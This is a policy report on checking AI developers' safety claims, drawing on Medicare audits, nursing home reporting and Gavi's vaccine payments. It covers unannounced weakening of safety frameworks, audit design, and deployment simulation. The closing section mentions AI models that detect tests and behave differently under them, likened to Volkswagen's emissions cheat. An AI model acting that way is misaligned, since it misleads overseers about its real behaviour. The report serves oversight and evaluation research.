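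OpenAI says it has used another substitute for repeating tests, which is to have outside assessors review its methods and evidence. It did this for some large experiments on worst-case misuse because, it says, few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run them. OpenAI reports that the assessors found gaps that mattered for its decisions and that it then addressed them. If accurate, this is useful because the assessors could influence the work before OpenAI relied on it. But the account comes from OpenAI itself, and assessors who review only methods and evidence have to take the recorded results largely on trust.

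Outside researchers repeated one developer's own cybersecurity tests and raised the score from 5% to 100%, but they did not overturn the developer's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous abilities. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR similarly accepted the company's overall conclusion about catastrophic risk but found parts of the supporting case weak or incomplete.

This is only moderately reassuring. These models' capabilities were probably well below a dangerous level, so even a poor measurement could lead to the right conclusion. As models become more capable, that margin shrinks, and an error of the same size could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

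### Changes that developers didn't announce

Developers can also change the rules they compare their results with, and say little about it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to measure how often this happens, using the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each developer published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

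Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, how much the company discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu classed a material change as "announced" if a reader could tell from the developer's explanation alone that the commitment had changed and in which direction, "partly announced" if the explanation mentioned only the commitment or its general subject, and "silent" if it mentioned neither.

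Eight of the twelve pairs came with an explanation, and together they contained 392 material changes. Of these, 134 were partly announced and 118 were silent. Zhu calculates a strict and a lenient rate:

strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The strict rate counts a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate does not. The other four pairs are all xAI's, and neither rate applies to them because xAI published no explanation of its revisions.

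| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 48% | 11% |
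| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 71% | 25% |

New commitments make up the rest of each total. Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, the share falls to just under half. Meta's revision, for example, weakened or removed 11 commitments and added 57.

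Some of the weakened commitments affect how outsiders can judge a result. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The revised version refers only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". A dispute like the one over Anthropic's 1.97 would be much harder to have without that number. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version kept only a clause allowing third-party evaluation at the company's discretion, and OpenAI's list of 12 changes did not include this one.

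The most important change in Anthropic's largest revision, version 3.0, was dropping its promise to pause development. The company explained at length why it was loosening commitments of that kind. But it didn't mention in that explanation that it had also removed a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

Companies did not fully announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, though it was tiny in some. Zhu doesn't infer that companies were hiding anything. The people who write the explanations may be more interested in the measures they have added. Even so, someone who reads only the explanations will tend to think that a framework has become stricter than it has.

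The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and other runs and models checked the results. No other person coded the changes independently. As a check, two models coded a sample of 50 changes. Their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which affects the strict rate. They matched Zhu's in 94% of cases on whether the explanation pointed to the change at all, so the lenient rate is more reliable. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments also lowered the strict rate from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

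A developer can legally leave a change to its safety framework unmentioned when it explains a revision. California's SB 53 gives a large developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the developer can justify a revision without listing what changed. The EU Code of Practice asks for a record of how and why the framework changed, which a general description can satisfy. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, but there is no sign that it made the explanations more complete.

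Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Publishing a marked-up copy of the old text does most of this automatically. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the change to version 3.0. Zhu traced one of those five revisions and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written explanations omitted two of them on the strict reading.

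Readers can't always compare versions of a developer's documents. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a document with a changed version under the same label or web address, and in two of them the changes were material. Anthropic's separate compliance framework includes a detailed list of changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

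### Missing context, and what nobody has measured

Outside testers' reports also have gaps. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored for completeness, seven came from outside organisations: METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo. All seven scored zero for describing how the testers were chosen and paid. Only three reports scored above zero on this point, and all three came from developers.

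The outside testers' reports scored slightly higher overall, averaging 0.98 out of 2 across the nine parts of the assessment, compared with 0.80 for the 13 developers' reports. Both the difference and the sample are small, and scores varied widely even within a single company, with Google DeepMind's four documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. Of all 20 reports, 12 gave some information about the testers' expertise, but only three described their background. Most reports discussed limitations in general terms without connecting them to particular choices of method.

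None of these studies estimates how often developers' safety results are inflated, or by how much. Zhu measures how completely companies explain changes to their rules, and Staufer and colleagues measure how fully testers describe their work, but a result can be accurate or too favourable regardless of how well it is documented. METR's reviews are more thorough, but they cover only a few claims by one company that volunteered for scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by researchers from universities, think tanks and companies, concludes that people outside the leading companies cannot reliably check those companies' claims about safety and security.

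Health economists estimated the distortion in Medicare by comparing whole counties, without needing to know which diagnoses were false. A similar estimate for AI would require someone with no stake in the outcome to repeat a representative sample of several developers' tests on the same models, with enough detail to reproduce the original conditions.

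## How much gaming can random audits catch and deter?

Repeating every test behind a system card would cost about as much as running them did, so outside checkers have to choose what to examine. In a random audit, they examine cases drawn by chance, so the reporter cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. In a targeted audit, they examine cases that seem suspicious. Both kinds can uncover wrong numbers after publication and deter people from reporting them. Deterrence may be worth more, because it affects cases that auditors never see.

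### The penalty has to outweigh the gain

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in 1968, in a paper on crime. Someone who stands to gain from breaking a rule, and who weighs the risks, will hold back only if the expected punishment is larger than the gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose gaming a safety test lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $20 million, which it keeps even if caught. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty must exceed $80 million to make gaming unprofitable on average. If the developer also had to give up the $20 million when caught, an additional penalty of more than $60 million would be enough.

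The chance of catching a bad result is the chance that auditors examine it multiplied by the chance that they recognise the problem when they do. If auditors examine half of all results and recognise half of the bad ones they examine, they catch 25% of bad results. They could double that to 50% either by examining every result or by learning to recognise every bad one they examine.

Leder-Luis and Malani attribute healthcare fraud partly to expected penalties that are too low. The US government recovers more than $5 billion a year through anti-fraud enforcement, while federal health insurance programmes made more than $100 billion in improper payments in 2023. Many of those payments were honest mistakes, so the two figures don't give a detection rate. Still, Leder-Luis and Malani think the government probably recovers only a small part of what it loses to fraud.

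Becker's condition applies to people who weigh a penalty against a gain. A team that reruns every alarming test result because it sincerely suspects a bug isn't making that calculation. Audits can still change that team's behavior by giving its employer a reason to pay for finding mistakes that the employer could otherwise ignore.

### Surprise checks and announced ones

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 why an auditor with a limited budget should usually choose cases at random. In their model, people know their own income, and an authority can verify a report only by paying for an audit. Auditing some reports with certainty wastes money, because a reporter who faces a heavy penalty will tell the truth even when the chance of an audit is well below 100%. They also found that the authority should reward people it audits and finds honest.

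A predictable rule for choosing what to audit also has a practical weakness, because developers can learn it. If an auditor always checks the bioweapons tests and never the honesty tests, a developer knows the auditor won't catch carelessness in the honesty tests.

But unpredictable audits can fail to deter gaming when they are rare. Edward Lazear made this argument in 2006, using speeding drivers and school tests as examples, and it also applies to a developer that reports ten safety results. Suppose the developer gains $1 million from each result it inflates and pays a $5 million penalty for each inflated result an auditor exposes. The auditor can check only one result but always detects inflation there. If the developer thinks the auditor is equally likely to check any of the ten, the expected penalty for inflating each one is $500,000, which is less than the gain, so the developer profits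 by inflating them all. If the auditor announces that it will check the bioweapons result, the developer reports that one honestly and inflates the other nine.

With a penalty of $15 million, a surprise check works better than an announced one. The surprise check creates an expected penalty of $1.5 million per result, which deters gaming on all ten, while an announced check still protects only one. Announcing the target therefore makes sense when the budget and the penalties are too small to deter gaming on every result, or when one result matters far more than the rest.

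### What auditing hospital stays achieved

The best measurement of deterrence in health care comes from Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, four private firms that review hospital bills and reclaim wrong payments. In 2011 Medicare let them start challenging admissions that patients may not have needed, especially short stays, which were very profitable. The audits were targeted, with an algorithm flagging claims and a nurse or medical coder then usually reading the patient's records. That year, 57% of those manual reviews found nothing wrong, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much and 6% that it had paid too little. At the programme's peak the firms audited 4% of all hospital admissions.

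Each firm covered its own part of the country, and some were much more aggressive than others. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between firms, before and after the 2011 change. A one-percentage-point increase in the share of admissions audited led hospitals to admit 2% fewer patients, and the effect persisted after Medicare scaled the audits back. Every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. About 90% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and the rest from money the firms reclaimed. Shi estimates that the savings from 2011 to 2015 totalled more than $9 billion.

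Hospitals might have achieved this by turning away people who needed a bed. Shi tested for that with a 2013 rule that barred the firms from challenging the need for a stay that crossed two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. reaches the second midnight after 25 hours, while one who arrives at 1 a.m. needs 47 hours, so auditors are more likely to be able to challenge the second patient's stay. Hospitals in Florida responded by admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. The reduction reached 25% among the moderately ill. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, which suggests that most of them had not needed admission. The data did not include deaths outside hospital or other harm that never led to a return visit, so the study could have missed rare, severe harm.

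The Florida result also shows how precisely hospitals respond to a published rule about what auditors can examine. Their response was mostly beneficial, but a developer that knew auditors would never look at certain tests could respond just as precisely.

The programme also cost hospitals $178 to $218 in administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, or roughly $1.6 billion to $2 billion against savings of $9 billion. Most of this cost came in a single spike in 2011. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install software that compares a patient's records with the insurer's rules and advises whether an admission is necessary. Many unnecessary admissions were probably honest errors of judgement, and the audits made it worth paying to avoid them.

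The audits deterred hospitals even though the firms could not impose a penalty. They could only demand the payment back and refer suspected fraud to the authorities. This seems to contradict Becker's condition, because returning a gain leaves a hospital no worse off than if it had never had it. But a hospital that has to return the payment for an admission also loses the money it spent on treatment. An insurer that adds a diagnosis from an old record has spent very little, so it loses almost nothing beyond the gain. A developer also spends little to produce a favourable grade on a safety test, so simply making it correct its figure would probably deter less than these audits did.

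### Why only a random sample gives the overall error rate

The share of reviewed claims that were overpaid, 37%, is a poor guide to hospital bills in general, because an algorithm had picked those claims for looking wrong. To estimate the overall rate, Medicare runs a separate programme, Comprehensive Error Rate Testing. Each year it draws a random sample of tens of thousands of claims, asks for the medical records and checks whether they support the payment. For the 2024 fiscal year, it estimated that 7.66% of spending in traditional Medicare, or $31.7 billion, was improper.

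In a random audit, reviewers know each claim's chance of selection, so they can use the share of errors in the sample to estimate the share in the whole programme and calculate a margin of error. In a targeted audit, claims that are more likely to be wrong are also more likely to be selected, but by an unknown amount, so reviewers can't estimate the programme's overall error rate from the sample.

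Suppose 500 of 10,000 diagnoses are wrong. A good screening method flags 1,000 as suspicious, of which 300 are wrong. An audit of only the flagged diagnoses finds an error rate of 30%, six times the true rate of 5%, and misses the 200 errors among the diagnoses that looked normal. It also can't distinguish an honest insurer from one that cheats carefully if both submit diagnoses that look normal.

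A random audit can miss fraud and can also flag honest bills. Medicare's programme measures how often records fail to support a payment, which is not the same as fraud. Most of the improper payments in its estimate involved missing or inadequate paperwork, and the care itself may have been good. A bill for unnecessary care can pass if the records are in order.

A 2026 report by the health department's inspector general gives an extreme example of targeting. Private insurers had submitted diagnoses of acute stroke that appeared in doctors' records with no matching hospital record. These diagnoses were suspicious because people having a stroke nearly always go to hospital. Auditors sampled 97 members with such diagnoses and found that the medical records supported none of the diagnoses. The inspector general estimated that potential net overpayments for 2021 were $462 million.

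A law firm's commentary on Mondaq calls the audit inherently skewed and says that extrapolating from such a narrow group is statistically questionable. The charge of skew matters if anyone uses the result to judge insurers' other diagnoses, but it is a weaker objection to an estimate for the same suspicious group. If auditors drew the 97 at random from that group, they could be 95% confident that the records support no more than about 3% of its codes.

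Many of these errors may well be innocent, since a doctor can easily record an old stroke with the code for a new one. Insurers then passed the codes on and received the money. The inspector general urged CMS to block such codes before payment, but did not recommend recovering the money already paid. CMS said only that it would consider the report. Targeted audits are most useful for finding a specific, common error like this one, which a change in the rules could prevent, but they can't establish how common errors are overall.

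### The fight over extrapolating from a sample

CMS also audits Medicare Advantage insurers by checking the diagnoses they report for a sample of members against those members' medical records. Unsupported diagnoses lead to about $17 billion a year in overpayments, according to federal estimates cited in AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*, a notice from a nursing home association. MedPAC's $22 billion figure for coding intensity is different because it includes diagnoses that the records do support.

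An insurer's repayment depends on whether CMS may extrapolate from the audited sample. Suppose auditors check 200 of an insurer's 50,000 members and find an average overpayment of $500. The insurer repays $100,000 without extrapolation and about $25 million with it. Extrapolation also makes audits a much stronger deterrent, because without it each unsupported diagnosis has only a 0.4% chance of costing the insurer anything.

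In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards. It also dropped a planned allowance for errors in traditional Medicare, the part of the rule that insurers disputed most. CMS sets the value of each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's data, which also contain unsupported codes. If some people recorded as diabetic don't have diabetes, the average cost of a "diabetic" comes out too low, and so does the payment for someone who has the disease. Insurers argue that CMS should therefore recover only errors above the level in traditional Medicare. The argument is reasonable in principle, but its importance depends on how much those errors distort payments, which the two sides also dispute.

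Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on procedural grounds. According to Midpage's *Humana Inc. v. Becerra* (2025), the final rule was not a logical outgrowth of CMS's proposal, so the public had not had a fair chance to comment. Mintz (2025), a law firm, notes that CMS justified the final version with different reasons from those it gave in 2018. The judge also found that insurers had relied on the older policy and could face "enormous unforeseen costs" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*). By then, some insurers had already taken steps to repay extrapolated amounts under the rule.

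The government appealed in November 2025, and the two sides filed briefs until May 2026 (Georgetown Law, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*). No decision had been reported by early December 2026. On 16 November, CMS proposed new changes to the audits, which it estimates could collect an average of $9 billion for each payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). The changes are not final, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

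Collecting $9 billion would almost certainly require extrapolating from the audited records. In May 2025, CMS said it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts for each payment year, with 35 to 200 records from each. Even at 200 records per contract, $9 billion would come to more than $80,000 per record, several times what Medicare pays for a typical member in a year.

Delays also weaken these audits. CMS planned to begin auditing 2020 payments in early 2026, and still expected to recover money from its audits of 2011 to 2013 payments. If an insurer can earn 7% a year on its money, repaying a dollar without interest after 13 years costs it only about 41 cents in present value. Experts interviewed for AIR's *Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Risks in Medicare Advantage* also worried about small samples, the backlog and lengthy appeals.

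The inspector general runs separate audits of individual plans. Two of these, published in September 2026, found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan (reported in Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). This total doesn't separate doctors' mistakes from insurers' exaggeration.

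### Clinics in Kenya, factories in Gujarat

None of the Medicare evidence comes from a randomized experiment on inspections, but Guadalupe Bedoya, Jishnu Das and Amy Dolinger ran one with the Kenyan government, covering more than 1,300 clinics and hospitals in three counties. A lottery decided which local markets got a new inspection system. Under that system, inspectors scored each facility against a safety checklist, returned sooner to the weaker ones and could close the worst. Public and private facilities in those markets complied better with the safety standards, and patients didn't pay more or seek less care.

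The lottery makes it fairly certain that the inspections caused the improvement. But the experiment can't show how much surprise contributed, because facilities in the chosen markets could expect a visit. It is therefore stronger evidence for frequent inspection with real consequences than for random selection itself.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a less encouraging result. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the targets. In their 2018 paper, they report that these factories complied only slightly more often.

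The regulator's inspectors used what they knew about each factory to concentrate on the probable worst polluters. They visited some factories as often as ten times a year, while half of all factories received less than one visit a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, for whom the regulator generally reserved its severe penalties. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

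This is the strongest evidence against relying on random audits alone. It also fits Becker's condition, because doubling the chance of detection achieves little where detection rarely leads to a penalty. The regulator's advantage came from years of local knowledge and visible differences between factories. A new AI auditor would have neither at first, and the problems it looked for would be easier to hide than factory smoke.

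An auditor can use data to choose whom to check. Dhruv Grover, Sebastian Bauhoff and Jed Friedman (2019) studied a Zambian programme that paid clinics according to how many services they reported, which gave clinics a reason to overstate the number. Using reported and verified figures for 140 clinics, they compared random sampling with several ways of predicting which clinics were over-reporting. Machine learning found more of these clinics for the same number of visits.

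But the method depended on verified figures from a broad range of clinics. An auditor who visits only the predicted offenders will stop learning about everyone else, and clinics will have time to discover which patterns prompt a visit. Keeping part of the budget for random visits deals with both problems, though it means catching somewhat fewer offenders this year.

### Sampling inside a developer's report

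Medicare can sample from a vast number of claims, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each publishes a few major safety reports a year. Auditing two of twelve developers at random would reveal little about the other ten, because their tests differ so much. Each developer would also have only a one in six chance of being audited, so even if audits caught all gaming, the penalty would have to be more than six times the gain from gaming to deter it.

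There is much more to sample within a single report. A test may produce thousands of graded transcripts from several runs on several versions of a model. After the developer has finalized the figures it publishes, the auditor can draw a random sample of transcripts, regrade them without seeing the original grades, and compare the results. It can also run some of the same prompts on the released model to check that it behaves like the tested one. The developer must not control which items are sampled or learn which were chosen in time to alter the files.

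A fairly small sample can reveal that something is wrong. If a test has 2,000 transcripts and 2% of them are misgraded, there are 40 bad ones. A random sample of 100 will contain at least one about 87% of the time:

| Misgraded transcripts out of 2,000 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.2%) | 10% | 19% | 48% |
| 20 (1%) | 40% | 64% | 96% |
| 40 (2%) | 64% | 87% | Over 99% |

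These figures assume that the auditor recognises every misgraded transcript it sees. If it recognises only 70% of them, the 87% falls to about 76%. Missed transcripts are a realistic worry because Bin Safi's comparison of graders showed that human raters and AI graders often disagree about which answers are harmful.

Measuring the error rate takes more work than detecting an error. An auditor who finds two misgraded transcripts in a sample of 100 can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate lies between about 0.2% and 7%. With a pass mark of 3%, that range is too wide to settle whether the model should have passed. The auditor would need a larger or better-designed sample.

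An auditor can improve the design by sampling some groups more heavily. Bin Safi's small graders put many harmful answers in the evasion category, so the auditor might check half of the answers marked as evasion and only 5% of the plain refusals. If the auditor draws at random within each group and weights the results to account for the different sampling rates, the audit gets much of the benefit of targeting and can still estimate the overall rate.

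Auditors can also check whether the errors favor the model. When most of a model's answers are safe, most of a grader's random errors will be safe answers marked as violations, which make the model look worse. If nearly all the errors in a sample make the model look better, the grader is probably lenient, though the sample alone can't show whether the developer knew.

Nor does sampling reveal weak elicitation, because an auditor could agree with every grade and still have no idea what the model can do.

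### Runs that never reached the log

An auditor can only sample what was recorded. If a developer made ten runs and logged only the best one, the auditor could check every logged transcript and find no wrong grades.

Registering tests in advance, as Leech and colleagues recommend for research, closes much of this gap. A developer would file its plan with a regulator or auditor before testing a model. The plan would list the model version, the number of runs, the method for combining them, and the threshold. It could stay sealed until release so that the questions don't leak and competitors don't learn what is coming.

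The developer would then log every run of a registered test, including crashed and abandoned ones, number the runs consecutively, and record a reason for discarding any result. Engineers have to discard broken runs, so an auditor could sample the discarded runs from the log and check whether the reasons are valid and whether runs with the same fault but reassuring results were also discarded.

Someone also has to check that the log is complete, since a company can call a disappointing test "debugging" and leave it out. Gaps in the numbering are one sign that tests are missing. It is better to compare the log with records that other teams or outside suppliers keep for other reasons, such as bills for computing time or payments to human graders. This would work better for large, expensive tests, since a short test may use too little computing to stand out.

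Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one US government institute, which began requiring registration in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Registration makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the data, which could explain much of the drop. But standard care also improved between the two periods, leaving less room for a new treatment to show a benefit.

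Someone also has to check that researchers follow their registered plans. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans or protocols, and only nine reported their outcomes exactly as planned. The others left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Some changes may have had good reasons, but readers couldn't judge them because the papers didn't explain them. If AI tests were registered, someone would need to make the same comparison for every system card, which is manageable with so few developers.

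### Has anyone proposed this for AI developers?

The best-developed proposal for sampled checks covers model training and would need adapting for safety results. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could verify that a company or country follows agreed rules on large training runs. Specialised chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on. The owner would keep detailed training records, and inspectors would check the fingerprints from a random sample of chips against those records. Because a large training run uses many chips for a long time, a modest sample would have a high chance of including at least one of those chips. The same idea could help show that a developer tested the model it later released, but the sample would probably miss a safety test that ran for an hour on a few chips.

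*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends periodic deep assessments of slow-changing areas such as governance, extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Auditors would define their own measures and adjust the scope as issues emerge, instead of only confirming tests that the company selected. That would make an audit harder to prepare for, even if the company knows the date. Automated monitoring of every run could also be better than sampling, if it includes runs the company would rather not disclose.

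The report grades audits on four levels of assurance. The first level is the best of current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the report says neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

Current laws and voluntary agreements do not appear to require random or unannounced checks. The Illinois law comes closest, because it gives auditors access to whatever they reasonably need and requires them to explain their methods. Starting in 2028, an auditor there could ask for a random sample of transcripts, but the developer will know months ahead that the audit is coming, and the law does not require it to log every run.

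## Can reported results be checked against what happens later?

Outcome-linked verification compares a reported result with later events or with independent records of the same events. It can find events that the reporter never wrote down, which an audit of the reporter's own files would miss. For example, if a nursing home's safety report leaves out a fall that broke a resident's hip, the hospital's Medicare bill for the treatment is still a record of the injury, written by someone with no stake in how safe the home looks.

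### Falls that hospitals recorded

American nursing homes must fill in a standard assessment when a resident goes into hospital, with a question about falls that caused a major injury, such as a fracture. Medicare publishes each home's fall rate, and the rate for long-stay residents counts towards a star rating that families use to choose a home.

*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) linked hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 with nursing homes' assessments of the same residents. It included only falls after which the resident went straight from the home to hospital and straight back, so the home almost certainly knew about the injury. Homes had reported 57.5% of these 150,828 falls. The correlation between a home's published fall rate and the rate calculated from hospital bills was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match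 and 0 is no relationship. A family comparing published rates would have learned very little about which homes were safer.

The same form also asks about falls in the month before a resident moved in, which nobody would blame on the home. Homes reported 94.3% of those, although they had to learn about them from relatives and medical records. This suggests that homes under-report when a fall might be their fault. Sanghavi and colleagues say the difference could also be innocent, because admission paperwork may work better than discharge paperwork. Staff may not know how bad an injury is when the ambulance leaves, and some homes did record the fall but not a major injury.

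HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) used a similar method for the year to June 2023 and found that the problem had barely changed. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 serious falls. Those with published fall rates of 2% or less had left out almost two-thirds of their serious falls, while those with rates of 5% or more had left out about a third. Some of this pattern is automatic, because leaving out falls lowers a home's published rate, but it means that the homes that looked safest were often the worst at reporting. One five-star home in New York reported three of its 13 serious falls and had a published rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

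The inspector general did not determine why homes left out falls, so we know the published rates are wrong but not whether the cause was error or selective reporting. For-profit homes left out 45% of falls and government-owned homes 33%, which fits a financial motive. But the share left out also ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, so local training and inspection may matter more than ownership.

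CMS agreed to improve the data. It has set up audits of selected homes' medical records and plans to add hospital bills to the calculation of fall rates. Its expert panel split evenly between two ways of adding them. The narrower one would add only falls that a home had recorded as causing little or no injury and a hospital had diagnosed as serious, so a home could still keep a fall out of its rate by not recording it. The broader one would also add falls that appear only in hospital records. HHS OIG still lists both of its recommendations as open, with an update due in January 2027.

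### Staffing and payroll

Medicare also rates nursing homes on how many nurses they have. Homes used to report their staffing from around the time of their annual inspection, and Medicare rarely audited the figures. Medicare began collecting daily staffing figures based on payroll records in 2016 and has used them in its star ratings since April 2018, according to VUMC's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019).

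A 2019 study by Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski found that nursing homes' self-reported staffing figures were higher than the payroll figures 70% of the time (Kacik, 2019, *Nursing Home Staffing Levels Often Fall Below CMS Expectations*). Staffing also rose before and during inspections and fell afterwards. Many of the self-reported figures may therefore have been true for the days they covered but misleading about the rest of the year. Grabowski pointed out that homes might need extra staff to help with an inspection, so the timing does not prove that they added staff to look better.

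In this case CMS replaced the self-reported number instead of checking it. Homes still submit the payroll data themselves, but an auditor can compare it with what they paid their staff. In 2018, CMS announced that a home would drop to one star for staffing if it went seven days in a quarter without a registered nurse. HHS OIG found that the number of homes reporting such days then fell by 27%, while the number reporting days with some nurse time but less than the required eight hours rose by 7%. OIG considered this an overall improvement, and residents are presumably better off with a nurse for part of the day than with none. But some homes also appear to have done just enough to avoid the penalty.

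### Paying for vaccinations by the child

Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, used to pay governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating with three doses against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared the reports with household surveys. Governments in the programme had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, about $140 million more than the survey figures supported. Eight countries, however, had understated their progress.

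Gavi disputed the size of the gap. Its *Immunisation services support ISS update* estimated possible overpayments of $30 million to $40 million, to only eight countries. Gavi said the researchers had mixed start-up grants with reward payments and had included two countries that never received a reward. Those objections are fair, but Gavi's own check was less independent because it used World Health Organization and UNICEF estimates, which draw partly on the countries' own reports. The surveys have a weakness too because, as Gavi pointed out, they depend partly on mothers remembering when and how often their children were vaccinated.

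Nobody found that governments had misused the money, and a health ministry may not have known that its figure was wrong. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) identifies two ways official statistics in Africa came to exaggerate progress. Governments misreported vaccinations to the donor paying for them, and front-line staff misled governments, as when schools overstated enrolment after their funding came to depend on pupil numbers. The bonus probably can't explain the whole gap between official vaccination counts and survey estimates, because the gap tends to be about as large for other vaccines.

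Gavi suspended payments while it reviewed the evidence and later ended the scheme. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) describes the 2014 rules for a successor, which required two household surveys every five years and independent checks of official data. If two estimates of coverage differed by more than 5%, the country had to explain why and plan improvements. Gavi kept using the official counts because it wanted timely data and didn't want to build a parallel system. The surveys were too infrequent to replace those counts, but frequent enough that a government could expect someone to notice a large exaggeration.

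### Which AI results predict something countable?

An AI developer can best check test results against its records of how the model behaves with real users. If a test finds that a model falsely claims to have finished a task 2% of the time, the developer can look for the same fault in real conversations after release. The results of a test of whether the model can help build a biological weapon can hardly be checked this way, since few people attempt to build one and those who do will try to hide it.

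Even for common faults, reported results are rarely compared with what happens after release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the US standards agency NIST, which found that monitoring after release is still much less developed than testing before it. The paper concludes that there is little evidence on whether the test results hold in real use.

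The best published attempt to find out is OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The paper describes how the company takes past conversations with users, has an unreleased model write new replies and counts how often it misbehaves. OpenAI uses these counts to forecast the model's behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before they saw the outcomes.

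*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports how often the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 92% of the time. A more traditional test, built from deliberately challenging prompts, was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Such prompts can still be useful for exposing a model's worst behaviour, which is what developers design them to do, but a better score on them isn't good evidence that users will see less misbehaviour.

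The simulation was less successful where the rate of misbehavior had changed little. A simple alternative is to forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation beat that forecast in only three of nine cases where the rate had changed little, compared with eight of 11 where it had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers attribute the weaker result partly to a fixed bias in their method, which matters most when the true change is small.

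Replayed conversations also looked much closer to real traffic than traditional tests did on measures of whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Gasser and colleagues compare the risk of a model behaving differently under test to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test was over. Measuring exhaust on the road could expose this change, which repeating the same test would never have revealed.

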